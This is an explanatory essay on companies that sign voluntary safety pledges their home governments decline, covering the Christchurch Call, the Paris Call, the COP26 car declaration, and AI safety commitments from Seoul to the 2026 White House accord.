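# When firms commit to safety measures their home governments decline to endorse

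## What counts as a firm committing further than its government?

Companies sometimes sign international safety pledges that their own government has declined to sign. In May 2019, for example, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, asked governments and technology companies to sign the Christchurch Call, a set of promises to keep terrorist and violent extremist material off the internet. Two months earlier, a white supremacist had killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter signed the Call, but the United States, where all five had their headquarters, did not. According to CNN's *Trump administration declines to join Christchurch Call to Action* (2019), the White House said it continued "to support the overall goals" of the Call but was not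 in a position to join. Euronews attributed the refusal to concerns about freedom of speech.

Four parties matter in these cases. The firm makes a voluntary pledge, a public promise that no law requires. Its home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. A host government is that of another country where the firm sells, produces or signs a pledge. The convener, which may be a government, a foundation or another body, drafts the text and gathers the signatures. One party can fill two of these roles, as France did in 2019 when it was both host and convener for the American platforms. Divergence is the gap between the firm's pledge and its home government's stated position, and it ranges from abstention to active opposition.

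Whether a commitment goes further than a government's has to be judged firm by firm. DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* counts seven of the eight corporate signatories as American, which appears to be a mistake. The list in the French Embassy in Brunei's *The Christchurch Call to Action* includes two French firms, Dailymotion and Qwant, and names YouTube separately from its owner, Google, which leaves five American companies. The French firms did not diverge from their government, because their own president had convened the initiative they signed.

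### Why a firm can sign a declaration but not a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law (Article 2), and says that a treaty in force binds its parties (Article 26). A companion convention, the *1986 VCLTIO*, extended the rules to international organisations. Neither convention covers companies. Article 3 of the 1969 convention recognises that agreements outside its scope may still have legal force, so a company and a foreign state can make a binding contract, but that contract is not a treaty.

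In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952), the International Court of Justice considered whether a company's contract with a foreign state also bound the company's home government. Iran and the company had signed an oil concession in 1933, after mediation by the League of Nations. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, the United Kingdom took up the company's claim and argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments. The Court rejected this argument because the United Kingdom was not a party to the contract, and Iran could not claim from the United Kingdom what it could claim from the company. If an oil concession did not bind the home government, a company's signature on a voluntary declaration surely does not. The two conventions also do not require the company to ask its government before signing.

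Declarations avoid the problem because they create no treaty obligations for anyone. The Christchurch Call describes its contents as "collective, voluntary commitments", so a search engine company and a state can both sign it.

### Degrees of divergence

In the mildest case, a government supports a measure's aim but doesn't sign it. The White House did this with the Christchurch Call, and the United States did something similar with cars in November 2021, when Britain used the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow to launch a declaration on ending sales of polluting vehicles. The BBC's *COP 26* reported that Ford and General Motors signed, while the United States and China did not. Yet the Biden administration had issued an executive order that August to speed the adoption of zero-emission cars and trucks. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, cited the order and called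 the country's absence from the declaration disappointing. The two carmakers and their government had much the same aim, although only the carmakers signed.

A government that declines to endorse a text may also object only to the commitments for governments, and not to those for firms. In the Christchurch Call, governments promised to enforce their laws against extremist material and to consider regulation, while companies promised to prevent uploads, review their algorithms and publish figures on removals. The free-speech objection fits this reading, because the First Amendment restrains the American government and leaves private platforms free to moderate as they like. DFRLab was unpersuaded by the objection, and pointed out that the text did not mention speech codes imposed by governments.

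Some governments object to a forum regardless of the text it produces. The United States did not sign the statement from the 2025 Paris AI summit. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios repeated that his country "totally reject[s] global governance of AI". The United States still signed the New Delhi declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) took this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while it opposes international rules and new international bodies. If that is right, a government can publicly reject a forum without objecting to what its companies promise there.

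A government's refusal to endorse a measure is different when it thinks the measure itself is wrong. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that in September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported. He saw AI as a contest with China and wanted minimal regulation.

A home government can go further and penalise firms for doing what they pledged, through its contracts, investigations or regulators. It can be hard to tell when a government has done this. Hours after declining the Christchurch Call, the Trump administration opened a "tech bias" initiative to collect complaints of censorship by Facebook, Google and Twitter. DFRLab read it as preparation for possible regulatory action, and thought the most likely trigger was Facebook's ban on white nationalist content, which the company had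 introduced in response to the Christchurch attacks. The initiative was a threat aimed at conduct close to the pledge, but not yet a penalty.

Finally, a government may endorse a pledge and later withdraw its support, so that a firm goes further than its government without changing its own commitments. The closest example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* presented them as building on voluntary commitments the United States had already obtained from AI companies. By the Paris summit, Vice-President JD Vance was talking of "hand-wringing about safety", and the American AI Safety Institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Brookings noted. The US government had never signed the Seoul commitments, so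 the change was in the policy around them, and people could reasonably disagree about when it happened.

A government can hold several of these positions at once, and it does not move through them in order. Two weeks after the report of Trump's refusal to slow down, he hosted the leading American AI companies at the White House, where six of them signed a safety accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The terms included independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. So one has to ask whether an administration supports a particular measure, rather than AI safety pledges in general.

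### Three kinds of pledge

A joint declaration is a text offered to both governments and firms for signature, often with separate promises for each group. In the UK government's *COP26 declaration on accelerating the transition to 100% zero emission cars*, national governments signed paragraph A, on all new car and van sales, and manufacturers signed paragraph D, on their own sales in leading markets. Both groups promised only to "work towards" the target. The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which Macron launched in November 2018, is also a joint declaration. The Council of Europe's *Paris Call on cyberspace* lists more than 50 states and 130 corporations and groups among its early supporters. A home government's absence from a joint declaration is easy to see because other governments have signed it.

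In a firms-only pledge such as the Seoul commitments, no government is asked to sign, even if governments convened it. Britain and South Korea gathered the signatures, but only the companies made promises. They agreed to publish a safety framework, meaning rules for measuring severe risks and acting on the results; to set out which risks they would consider intolerable; and, in the extreme case, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The American government's absence from that list is not evidence of its position, because nobody invited it to sign. Its position has to be inferred from speeches, orders and conduct, which are more open to dispute. The companies also agreed to take input on their risk thresholds from "home governments as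 appropriate", which would require a home government with some interest in the subject.

A regulator-backed code, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is one that firms may choose to sign and that a regulator accepts as a way of complying with binding law. Signing is voluntary only in a limited sense, because a firm must comply with the law either way and may sign simply because the code is the easiest way to do so.

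### Why a firm might sign anyway

One obvious reason for a firm to commit further than its government is access to foreign markets. At the New Delhi summit, AI companies endorsed commitments that the Indian government had announced. Anthropic disclosed there that India had become its second-largest market, and Microsoft was building on $17.5 billion it had committed to the country the year before. Nolan (2026) reported the pledges and the investments from the same week in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. These business ties suggest an interest in staying on good terms with the host government, but they do not establish that this interest led the companies to sign.

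A firm may also sign to satisfy customers and staff who would object if it didn't. Or it may hope to prevent stricter rules. After the Christchurch attacks, Euronews noted, foreign governments said they were ready to act themselves. But this motive does not explain all support for such commitments. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, welcomed the Seoul commitments because they would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

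A less flattering motive is to raise rivals' costs. A company that already meets a standard loses little by promising to meet it, and gains if competitors have to spend money to catch up. Trump and his allies made a broadly similar charge in 2026 when they dismissed the case for an AI slowdown as overblown or self-serving. But the tactic works only if rivals also sign or a government later turns the pledge into law. Ford's signing of the COP26 declaration cost Volkswagen, Toyota, Renault-Nissan and Hyundai-Kia nothing, because none of them signed it.

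The remaining motive is conviction, as some executives believe the measure is right. At the time of the Seoul summit, Anthropic's head of global affairs spoke as the representative of a "safety-focused organization". A firm with any of the other motives would issue much the same statement, so an observer could identify a sincere firm only by conduct that an insincere one would find too burdensome.

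### The cases

| Case | Date | Convener | Firms | Home government's position | Kind of pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals | 1986–1988 | None | DuPont and other producers | US was pressing for international controls | Firms-only |
| Supply-chain codes | From the 1990s | Industry bodies, unions, campaign groups | Mainly consumer brands | Mostly neutral | Mostly firms-only |
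| Global Network Initiative (internet freedom) | 2008 | Firms, human rights groups, investors, academics | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo | US favoured internet freedom abroad; its own surveillance later conflicted with the principles | Firms-only |
| Paris Call | November 2018 | France | Microsoft, Google and others | US declined; joined November 2021 | Joint declaration |
| Christchurch Call | May 2019 | New Zealand, France | Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter | US supported the goals but abstained; joined May 2021 | Joint declaration |
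| COP26 cars declaration | November 2021 | United Kingdom | Ford, General Motors | US supported the aim but abstained | Joint declaration |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | United Kingdom, South Korea | 16 at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | US favourable in 2024, cooler from 2025 | Firms-only |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | European Commission | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | US critical of EU rules on AI | Regulator-backed code |
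| New Delhi commitments | February 2026 | India | Leading AI developers and Indian firms | US signed the separate summit declaration | Firms-only |
| White House accord | September 2026 | United States | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | US was the convener | Firms-only |
| Anthropic's training delay | November 2026 | None | Anthropic | US president had rejected an AI slowdown | One firm's own measure |

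A case counts as true divergence if the home government refused, opposed or abandoned the measure, or did something close to it, while the firm's promise stood. The Paris Call, the Christchurch Call and the COP26 declaration qualify for their American signatories. On the Paris Call, the gap lasted three years. The Trump administration declined to sign in 2018, Axios reported in *U.S. joins global cybersecurity partnership ignored by Trump* (2021). When the State Department announced U.S. support in *The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security* (Price, 2021), it tied the decision to a promise to renew engagement with the international community. This suggests that the earlier refusal was more an objection to the forum than to the norms. The gap on the Christchurch Call closed in May 2021, when the United States joined with a First Amendment reservation, which Psaki (2021)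 set out in *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*.

The EU code also qualifies, although a foreign law backs it. The Seoul commitments qualify only from 2025, and only if the change in American policy counts as a withdrawal of support.

Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027 over safety and security concerns. There was no convener and no text to sign. Trump had rejected a general slowdown of American AI, which is much broader than one company pausing one model. The delay still qualifies because the company did on a small scale what the president had said the country should not do.

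The remaining cases are partial comparisons. On ozone, the American government was ahead of its chemical industry for much of the time, and home governments were indifferent to most supply-chain codes. The Global Network Initiative's troubles came more from its home government's actions than from any stated objection to the pledge. The New Delhi commitments, on publishing data about AI use and testing models in more languages, contained little that Washington would oppose. The White House accord involves no divergence, but it is a useful comparison because it shows what some of the same companies will sign when their own government asks.

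## What happened when firms signed declarations their governments refused?

The Paris Call, the Christchurch Call and the Glasgow declaration on zero-emission cars are the clearest cases of firms diverging from their home governments, because both could choose whether to sign the same declaration. The effect of signing is still hard to measure.

### The Paris Call

Taheran's *France Calls for Global Cybersecurity* reports that every member of the European Union signed the Paris Call when Macron presented it in November 2018. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, HP and IBM also signed, as did 90 universities and non-governmental organisations. The United States did not sign, nor did China, Russia, Iran or Israel.

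The signatories affirmed their willingness to cooperate on nine goals. In the text that the French Foreign Ministry published, they are:

- preventing cyberattacks that cause significant or indiscriminate harm to people and critical infrastructure;
- protecting the "public core" of the internet;
- resisting foreign interference in elections;
- preventing the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage;
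- stopping the spread of malicious tools;
- making digital products more secure throughout their life;
- improving everyone's basic security habits;
- stopping companies and other private actors from "hacking back", or breaking into the systems of whoever attacked them;
- promoting international norms of responsible behaviour.

The declaration has no separate list of goals for firms, and several of its goals mainly concern what states do to one another. The signatories set no deadlines or reporting duties, and their only fixed plan was to meet again at two conferences in 2019. Jake Williams, a former member of the National Security Agency's hacking unit, told VICE News in *The US joined with Russia, China and North Korea* that the language was "so vague that it's meaningless". That is harsh, since the ban on hacking back is fairly specific, but it is hard to say what Microsoft or Google would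 have had to do to break most of the other promises.

The American government was slow to explain its refusal. The State Department first told VICE News that it was "not in a position to endorse" the document and gave no reason. It later said it supported the objectives but "had reservations with certain elements of the text itself", which it did not identify, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Hot air’ from Paris won’t power the future of cybersecurity*. Years later, ZDNET's *VP Harris announces US support for international cybersecurity partnership in Paris* attributed the refusal to the Trump administration's objection to the absence of China and Russia.

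Outside experts guessed at why the United States had not signed. Some pointed to President Trump's dislike of multilateral agreements. Paul Triolo, who had worked on cybersecurity in the US government, thought the cause might be "bureaucratic churn", because the White House had lost its cybersecurity coordinator that May. Others thought Washington wanted to avoid limits on offensive operations, having just loosened its own rules on them. This last explanation fits the pattern of absences. Axios' *U.S. hasn't signed cyber principles* reported that nearly all the major cyber powers except Britain had stayed away. If the explanation is right, the government was protecting a freedom that its software companies neither had nor wanted, so the companies gave up little by signing.

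Despite the government's refusal to sign, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, publicly backed the Call's goals and promised to work with the governments that had signed.

The United States joined the Call on 10 November 2021, when Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the decision during a visit to Paris (White House, *Vice President Harris Announces Initiatives on Space and Cybersecurity*, 2021). The State Department's spokesman, Price, denied that this was a change of policy. He said that developing norms for states was "uniquely the role and responsibility of states", and that the United States understood the Call's "broadly framed language" in that light. This may hint at the reason for its unexplained reservations in 2018, since the Call had companies and universities endorsing rules for governments. Price also urged companies to "take seriously their commitment"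 to secure their products, a commitment in the text his government had refused three years earlier.

### What the platforms promised after Christchurch

The Christchurch Call asked more of companies than the Paris Call did, but companies helped write it, which would have made it easier for them to sign. According to *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation* (Badiei, 2024), governments settled the text in bilateral negotiations with the major technology corporations. They consulted civil society groups only once it was final, and allowed no changes.

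On the day of the launch, the five American signatories also published a plan of their own, which Microsoft's *The Christchurch Call and steps to tackle terrorist and violent extremist content* (2019) sets out in nine points. Each company made five promises for its own services:

- to prohibit terrorist and violent extremist content in its terms of use;
- to give users a clear way to report it;
- to keep investing in technology that detects it;
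- to identify "appropriate checks" on livestreaming, such as vetting the people who stream;
- to publish regular reports on what it detected and removed.

The other four points covered joint work. The companies would develop shared data and tools, write an emergency protocol, educate the public, and support research and groups working against hatred.

The companies' nine-point plan was weaker than the Christchurch Call in some respects. Companies that signed the Call promised "immediate, effective measures" on livestreaming, a review of algorithms that might steer users towards extremist material, and an appeals process for people whose posts they removed. The plan includes neither the review nor the appeals process, so a company could complete it without meeting all its commitments under the Call.

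Facebook announced new restrictions on its live video service that day and claimed that they would have stopped the Christchurch attacker from streaming, as Cuthbertson (2019) reported in *Trump administration refuses to join post-Christchurch shooting pledge*. Euronews reported that the announcement came before the Paris meeting, which suggests that the summit at least determined its timing.

### A refusal that did not stop cooperation

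The White House argued in its statement, quoted more fully in *White House will not sign on to Christchurch agreement* (2019), that "the best tool to defeat terrorist speech is productive speech" and that governments should promote credible alternatives to extremist messages. DFRLab doubted that free speech was the real obstacle, because the same administration had joined a Group of Seven statement in May 2017 containing government policies "virtually identical" to those in the Call. The terrorists at issue were from Islamic State in 2017 and white nationalists in 2019.

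The objection is good, though perhaps not decisive. Governments and platforms joined the Call under the same text. By signing alongside Facebook, the US government could appear to be directing Facebook's content removals, which raises a First Amendment problem that a statement among seven governments does not.

Four months after its refusal, the United States agreed to sit on the advisory committee of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry body through which the platforms meant to carry out their joint promises. Microsoft (2019) listed it there alongside Britain, France, Canada, New Zealand and Japan. When the Biden administration joined the Call in May 2021, Ardern said the United States had been a "constructive, engaged partner" since the launch and called the signature a "formalization of that relationship", according to DW's *US to join New Zealand's online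 extremism fight* (2021). The divergence was therefore much smaller in practice than on paper, and the American platforms were never seriously working against their government, whatever its "tech bias" initiative may have threatened.

### How GIFCT changed

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017, two years before the attack. Its main tool is a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints computed from an image or video. When one member identifies terrorist content, it adds the hash to the database, and other members can search their own services for a match without exchanging the file. Each member decides under its own rules whether to remove what it finds.

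In September 2019, at the United Nations, the companies announced that GIFCT would become an independent organisation with its own executive director and staff. They also introduced the Content Incident Protocol, a procedure for attacks whose perpetrators film or stream the violence. GIFCT declares an incident, members share information and hashes, and each platform searches for copies. By 2021, GIFCT had tightened the test for declaring an incident, basing it on the presence of a perpetrator's video on a member's platform instead of the video's virality, according to its *Progress Continues for the Christchurch Call to Action* (2021).

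GIFCT grew from 17 member companies in May 2021 to 39 at the end of 2025, and its database grew from just over 200,000 hashes in 2019 to about 2.4 million. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) also records 14 activations of its incident procedures that year, in seven countries. In 2021 it had reported responding to more than 140 incidents in two years, but the two figures do not show a decline, because the earlier one included cases in which members only shared information to find out whether an attack had an online side.

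Growth in members matters more than growth in hashes for judging the pledge, because GIFCT makes companies meet conditions before they join. They must ban terrorist activity in a public policy, handle user reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights. The nine-point plan had not included an appeals process. In 2025, three platforms working with GIFCT's advisory programme produced a transparency report for the first time, which is a small but concrete result.

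X, formerly Twitter, ended its GIFCT membership in 2025 "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts", in GIFCT's words. It had helped found the organisation and was one of the five companies behind the nine-point plan, four points of which depended on working together. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) counted seven new members that year, including TikTok, Roblox, Snap and Anthropic.

GIFCT is also not fully independent of its member companies. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube sit on its operating board as founders, and the board provides its budget. Ordinary members elect up to two more companies to the board, and Discord and Twitch hold those seats for 2026. Governments have only an advisory role.

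Sources disagree about how much of this would have happened without the Call. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Christchurch Call* describes the initiative as "the driving impetus" for GIFCT's reform. It also lists three crisis protocols that did not exist at the time of the attack: the Call's own, the industry's and a European one. Howell (2024), in *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, argues that platforms did most of the real work themselves and that, even without the Call, they would very probably have released the tools it promoted. One tool for smaller platforms, for instance, came from Google.

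She is persuasive about individual tools, and the Call plainly did not produce the hash database. The reorganisation of GIFCT is more plausibly a result of the Call. The companies announced it at a meeting on the Call's progress, led by Ardern and Macron, and gave the new body the job of fulfilling the nine points. But an attacker had also just used their services to broadcast a massacre, and foreign governments were threatening to regulate. Because the attack also led to the pledge, nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

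### The evaluation that governments resisted

The best evidence on compliance should have come from the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, a group of more than 50 civil society organisations and individuals that New Zealand and France set up after complaints about the original negotiations. In May 2022 the network began a pilot evaluation of ten supporters of the Call. *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports* (Crump, 2024) lists them as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, India, New Zealand, Google (with YouTube), Meta, Microsoft and Twitter. The sample did not include the United States, which had joined a year earlier. The network sent out surveys and did desk research, then showed the draft reports to those it had assessed.

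The reaction was hostile. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN)* (2023), objections came from more senior people in governments and companies than had taken part in the evaluation. The network heard that if it published the reports, some countries would refuse to deal with it and relations with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". A majority of its members voted not to release them, and the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, resigned from the network in protest.

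This account comes from a party to the dispute, but New Zealand's government confirmed much of it. The government told Newstalk ZB that the Call's secretariat had received objections, or copies of them, and had warned that publication could undermine trust. The government declined to release the objections, so outsiders can't tell whether Google or Meta objected as strongly as the governments did. The secretariat was also in an awkward position, because New Zealand and France ran it and were two of the ten under assessment.

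The Christchurch Call Advisory Network eventually published a 20-page summary, the *Christchurch Call evaluation report* (2023). Its key findings, as quoted by Crump, include that it was "much harder to find evidence that supporters had implemented their commitments" than to find statements that they intended to. Even supporters that had done relevant work rarely linked it to the Call.

That finding means that four years after the signing, a friendly evaluator with access to the signatories could not establish what the pledge had changed. It does not show that the companies broke their word, because a platform that improves its detection software for several reasons has no particular cause to attribute the work to the Christchurch pledge. The finding covered governments as well as companies, so a state's signature did not obviously produce better evidence than a firm's.

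Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which could make companies answer, obtained more specific information. It asked Google, Meta, WhatsApp, X, Telegram and Reddit what they were doing about extremist and other harmful material between April 2023 and February 2024. According to Capital Brief's *eSafety report shows serious gaps in how tech firms tackle harmful content*, WhatsApp took more than a day to respond to user reports of terrorist and violent extremist material, and Meta's Threads took two and a half days. Google was using hashes to find only exact copies of such material, although technology to find altered versions was available. In 2019 Google had promised to keep investing in better detection, including "the extension or development of digital fingerprinting". It could say that it had kept to the wording of that promise, though an ordinary reader would have expected more.

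### The Call after its founders

Support for the Call widened, but its largest members seemed to become less attentive. Witton (2023) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Discord and Vimeo joined in November 2023, but that Macron criticised Google and Meta for missing a meeting that same week. By July 2024 the community included 56 governments and 19 online service providers, up from 17 countries, the European Commission and eight platforms at the start.

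New Zealand then stopped funding the Call, and on 1 July 2024 the Call's work passed to a non-profit foundation that relies on charities and on technology companies such as Meta and Microsoft. Wolbers (2024), in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, welcomed the change, arguing that companies that pay for a process have a stake in it and that taxpayers in one small country should not carry the cost. She conceded that firms do not always follow the bodies they fund. Meta, for example, had implemented 71% of the recommendations of its own Oversight Board, where Wolbers used to work. The drawback is that the organisation struggled to publish criticism when governments paid for it, and it now depends partly on firms it might need to criticise.

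The American position has become less certain again. In January 2026 the second Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from many international bodies, including the Global Counterterrorism Forum, the Freedom Online Coalition and a European centre on hybrid threats (Federal Register, 2026). These bodies work in the same fields as the Christchurch and Paris Calls, and the Christchurch text had praised the Global Counterterrorism Forum by name. Leaving them does not in itself revoke a signature on a voluntary declaration, but it leaves little reason to assume that the United States still gives much weight to either Call.

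### Cars at Glasgow

On 10 November 2021, the United States joined the Paris Call but did not sign the Glasgow declaration on zero-emission cars and vans. Ford and General Motors signed the declaration, as did nine other carmakers, according to Autocar: Mercedes-Benz, BYD, Volvo Cars, Jaguar Land Rover and five much smaller firms. Their target was to sell only zero-emission new cars and vans in leading markets by 2035 at the latest. Germany and China, home to Mercedes-Benz and BYD, also refused to sign, as did France and Japan.

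Germany's refusal came out of a dispute inside its caretaker government. Its transport minister, Andreas Scheuer, rejected the declaration because it left no room for synthetic fuels, which are made with renewable energy and work in ordinary engines. "The fossil combustion engine will be gone in 2035," he said in DW's *New alliance for combustion engine phaseout* (2021), "but the combustion technology will still be needed." Mercedes-Benz signed even though Scheuer, unlike the American government with the Christchurch Call, objected to the measure itself. DW reported no comparable explanation from Washington or Beijing.

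Most of the largest carmakers, including BMW, Stellantis and Honda, did not sign. According to Autocar, the Financial Times found that a key reason for some of them was that China, Germany and the United States had refused, along with doubts about how fast certain markets could change. People in the industry told DW that manufacturers feared committing to costly technology when governments had not committed to building charging points and stronger electricity grids.

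If a government's refusal deters the firms that most need its help, those that sign anyway are an unusual group, probably with electric plans already under way or less to lose. Studying only them will make it look easier than it is for firms to diverge from their governments. The American platforms showed no such hesitation over the Christchurch Call, probably because Facebook can change its livestreaming rules by itself, while a carmaker needs buyers and places for them to charge their cars. Bateman's *World's biggest carmakers fail to sign zero emissions pledge* quotes Volvo Cars' chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, as saying when he signed that "we can't realise zero-emission transport by ourselves."

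Some carmakers that did not sign still had ambitious plans for electric cars. Volkswagen already planned to sell only battery-electric cars in Europe by 2035, and Stellantis had promised an all-electric Opel range there by 2028.

The six large signatories allow a rough comparison, since four had home governments that refused and two, Volvo Cars and Jaguar Land Rover, had governments that signed. The companies' own announcements up to the end of 2025 give this picture:

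| Carmaker | Home government signed? | Plan around 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | No | All-electric passenger cars in Europe by 2030 | Dropped the 2030 date in 2024; ended the fully electric F-150 Lightning pickup in December 2025 |
| General Motors | No | No tailpipe emissions from new light vehicles by 2035, as an aspiration | Cut back electric production capacity in 2025 |
| Mercedes-Benz | No | Ready to go all-electric by 2030 where markets allowed | Said in 2024 that electric cars and hybrids might reach half of sales in the later 2020s |
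| BYD | No | Built electric, plug-in hybrid and petrol cars | Stopped making petrol-only cars in March 2022; still sells plug-in hybrids |
| Volvo Cars | Yes | Only fully electric cars by 2030 | Replaced this in September 2024 with 90–100% electric or plug-in hybrid |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Yes | Jaguar all-electric from 2025 | Had no new electric Jaguar on sale by the end of 2025 |

Five of the six carmakers retreated from their targets or fell behind, including some whose home governments had signed the declaration and some whose governments had not. Volvo Cars gave up its target date, although it had the most ambitious plan and its government backed the declaration. BYD went furthest in abandoning petrol-only cars, although China had refused to sign. On this evidence, a home government's signature made no visible difference to whether a carmaker kept its target.

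Six companies are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the confounders are serious. Demand for electric cars grew more slowly than Western manufacturers had expected, and the United States ended its federal tax credit for buyers in September 2025, which hurt Ford and General Motors regardless of what they had signed in Glasgow. BYD began as a battery maker and would have moved towards electric cars without the declaration. Volvo Cars belongs mostly to Geely, a Chinese group, and Jaguar Land Rover belongs to India's Tata Motors, so "home government" is a loose description for both. Sweden and Germany took opposite sides at Glasgow, but a 2023 European Union law on emissions from new cars then applied in both countries. The plans in the table were mostly for 2025 or 2030, but the Glasgow promise is for 2035, so a carmaker that has abandoned one of those plans has not yet broken it.

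## Which AI safety pledges have firms made without their government's backing?

Governments and companies have mostly signed separate AI pledges, often at the same summit, whereas both signed the Paris Call, the Christchurch Call and the Glasgow declaration. Readers therefore usually have to infer a government's view of what its companies promised on AI.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

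Nine of the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. By February 2025 four more had joined, two of them American (Nvidia and Magic) and two Chinese (MiniMax and 01.AI).

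Under the commitments, a company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds, the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitors how close each model comes to them. It explains which safeguards it would use, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). It also decides in advance what to do when a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if safeguards bring the risk back down, and if they can't, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. The company also promises to assign people and money to this work, publish its methods, and explain what part outsiders play.

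Each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies could both comply while tolerating very different risks. The commitments rely on outsiders, especially home governments, to limit that freedom. Companies agreed to take their home governments' input on thresholds, consider those governments' evaluations of their models, respect international agreements the governments had joined, and share details with them that were too sensitive to publish. The words "as appropriate" qualify much of this. If the US government loses interest, an American company therefore breaks no promise, but it loses one of the few outside checks in the text.

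### Zhipu and the missing Chinese signature

Governments produced two statements of their own in Seoul. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, in an online session that China did not attend. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement, which included plans to work on thresholds for severe risk, much as the companies had promised to do. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Every company on the original list except Zhipu came from a country that had signed at least one of the two statements, so at that point Zhipu was the only one whose position visibly differed from its government's.

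Beijing's reasons are unclear, but it seems unlikely that it objected to the substance of the commitments. Six months before the Seoul summit, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's first AI safety summit, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, a state-backed industry alliance gathered safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu. Some of these overlapped with the Seoul text, including those on safety teams, transparency and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses).

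### How American support for the commitments faded

In May 2024, by contrast, the US government had gone further than the American signatories. It signed both Seoul statements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and in August 2024 the government's AI Safety Institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models.

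President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement. Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order. In February Vice-President Vance went to the Paris summit and, as the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios later put it, tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The companies had promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks for handling severe risks by that same summit. Their deadline therefore came just as their government was turning its attention away from safety, and not all of them met it.

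The government continued some work on AI safety. The renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation kept testing models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it the job of evaluating frontier systems for national security risks. A company that wanted to share sensitive test results with its home government, as the Seoul text provides, could still send them to the center. But the government had dropped the reporting duty, the official view that safety came first, and its diplomatic support for safety summits.

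The administration's main complaint also didn't apply neatly to the commitments. In Paris, Vance suggested that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, the government should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. Kratsios made the same argument a year later in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), saying that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents". Both men were talking about public policy, which binds everybody, while the Seoul commitments bind only the firms that signed them. But this distinction has weakened, because a voluntary promise can become the model for the regulation that Vance distrusted. California passed a law in 2025 that obliges large developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union's code asks for something similar. Duball notes that state legislatures have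 kept passing AI laws despite attempts in Congress to override them.

### Why the Paris refusal is weak evidence about companies

The United States' refusal to sign the Paris summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI is probably its best-known dissent on the subject. But the refusal is little evidence of what American companies would support, because France asked states and bodies such as the European Union to sign. No American company endorsed the statement against its government's wishes.

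The refusal is also weak evidence of attitudes to safety, because the statement dealt mainly with access to AI, competition, work, energy use and international cooperation. On severe risks, it did little more than praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments companies had made there. Britain also refused to sign, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unhappy with the Paris summit for nearly the opposite reason to Vance. He called it a "missed opportunity" because he thought it had not treated the speed and risks of AI with enough urgency.

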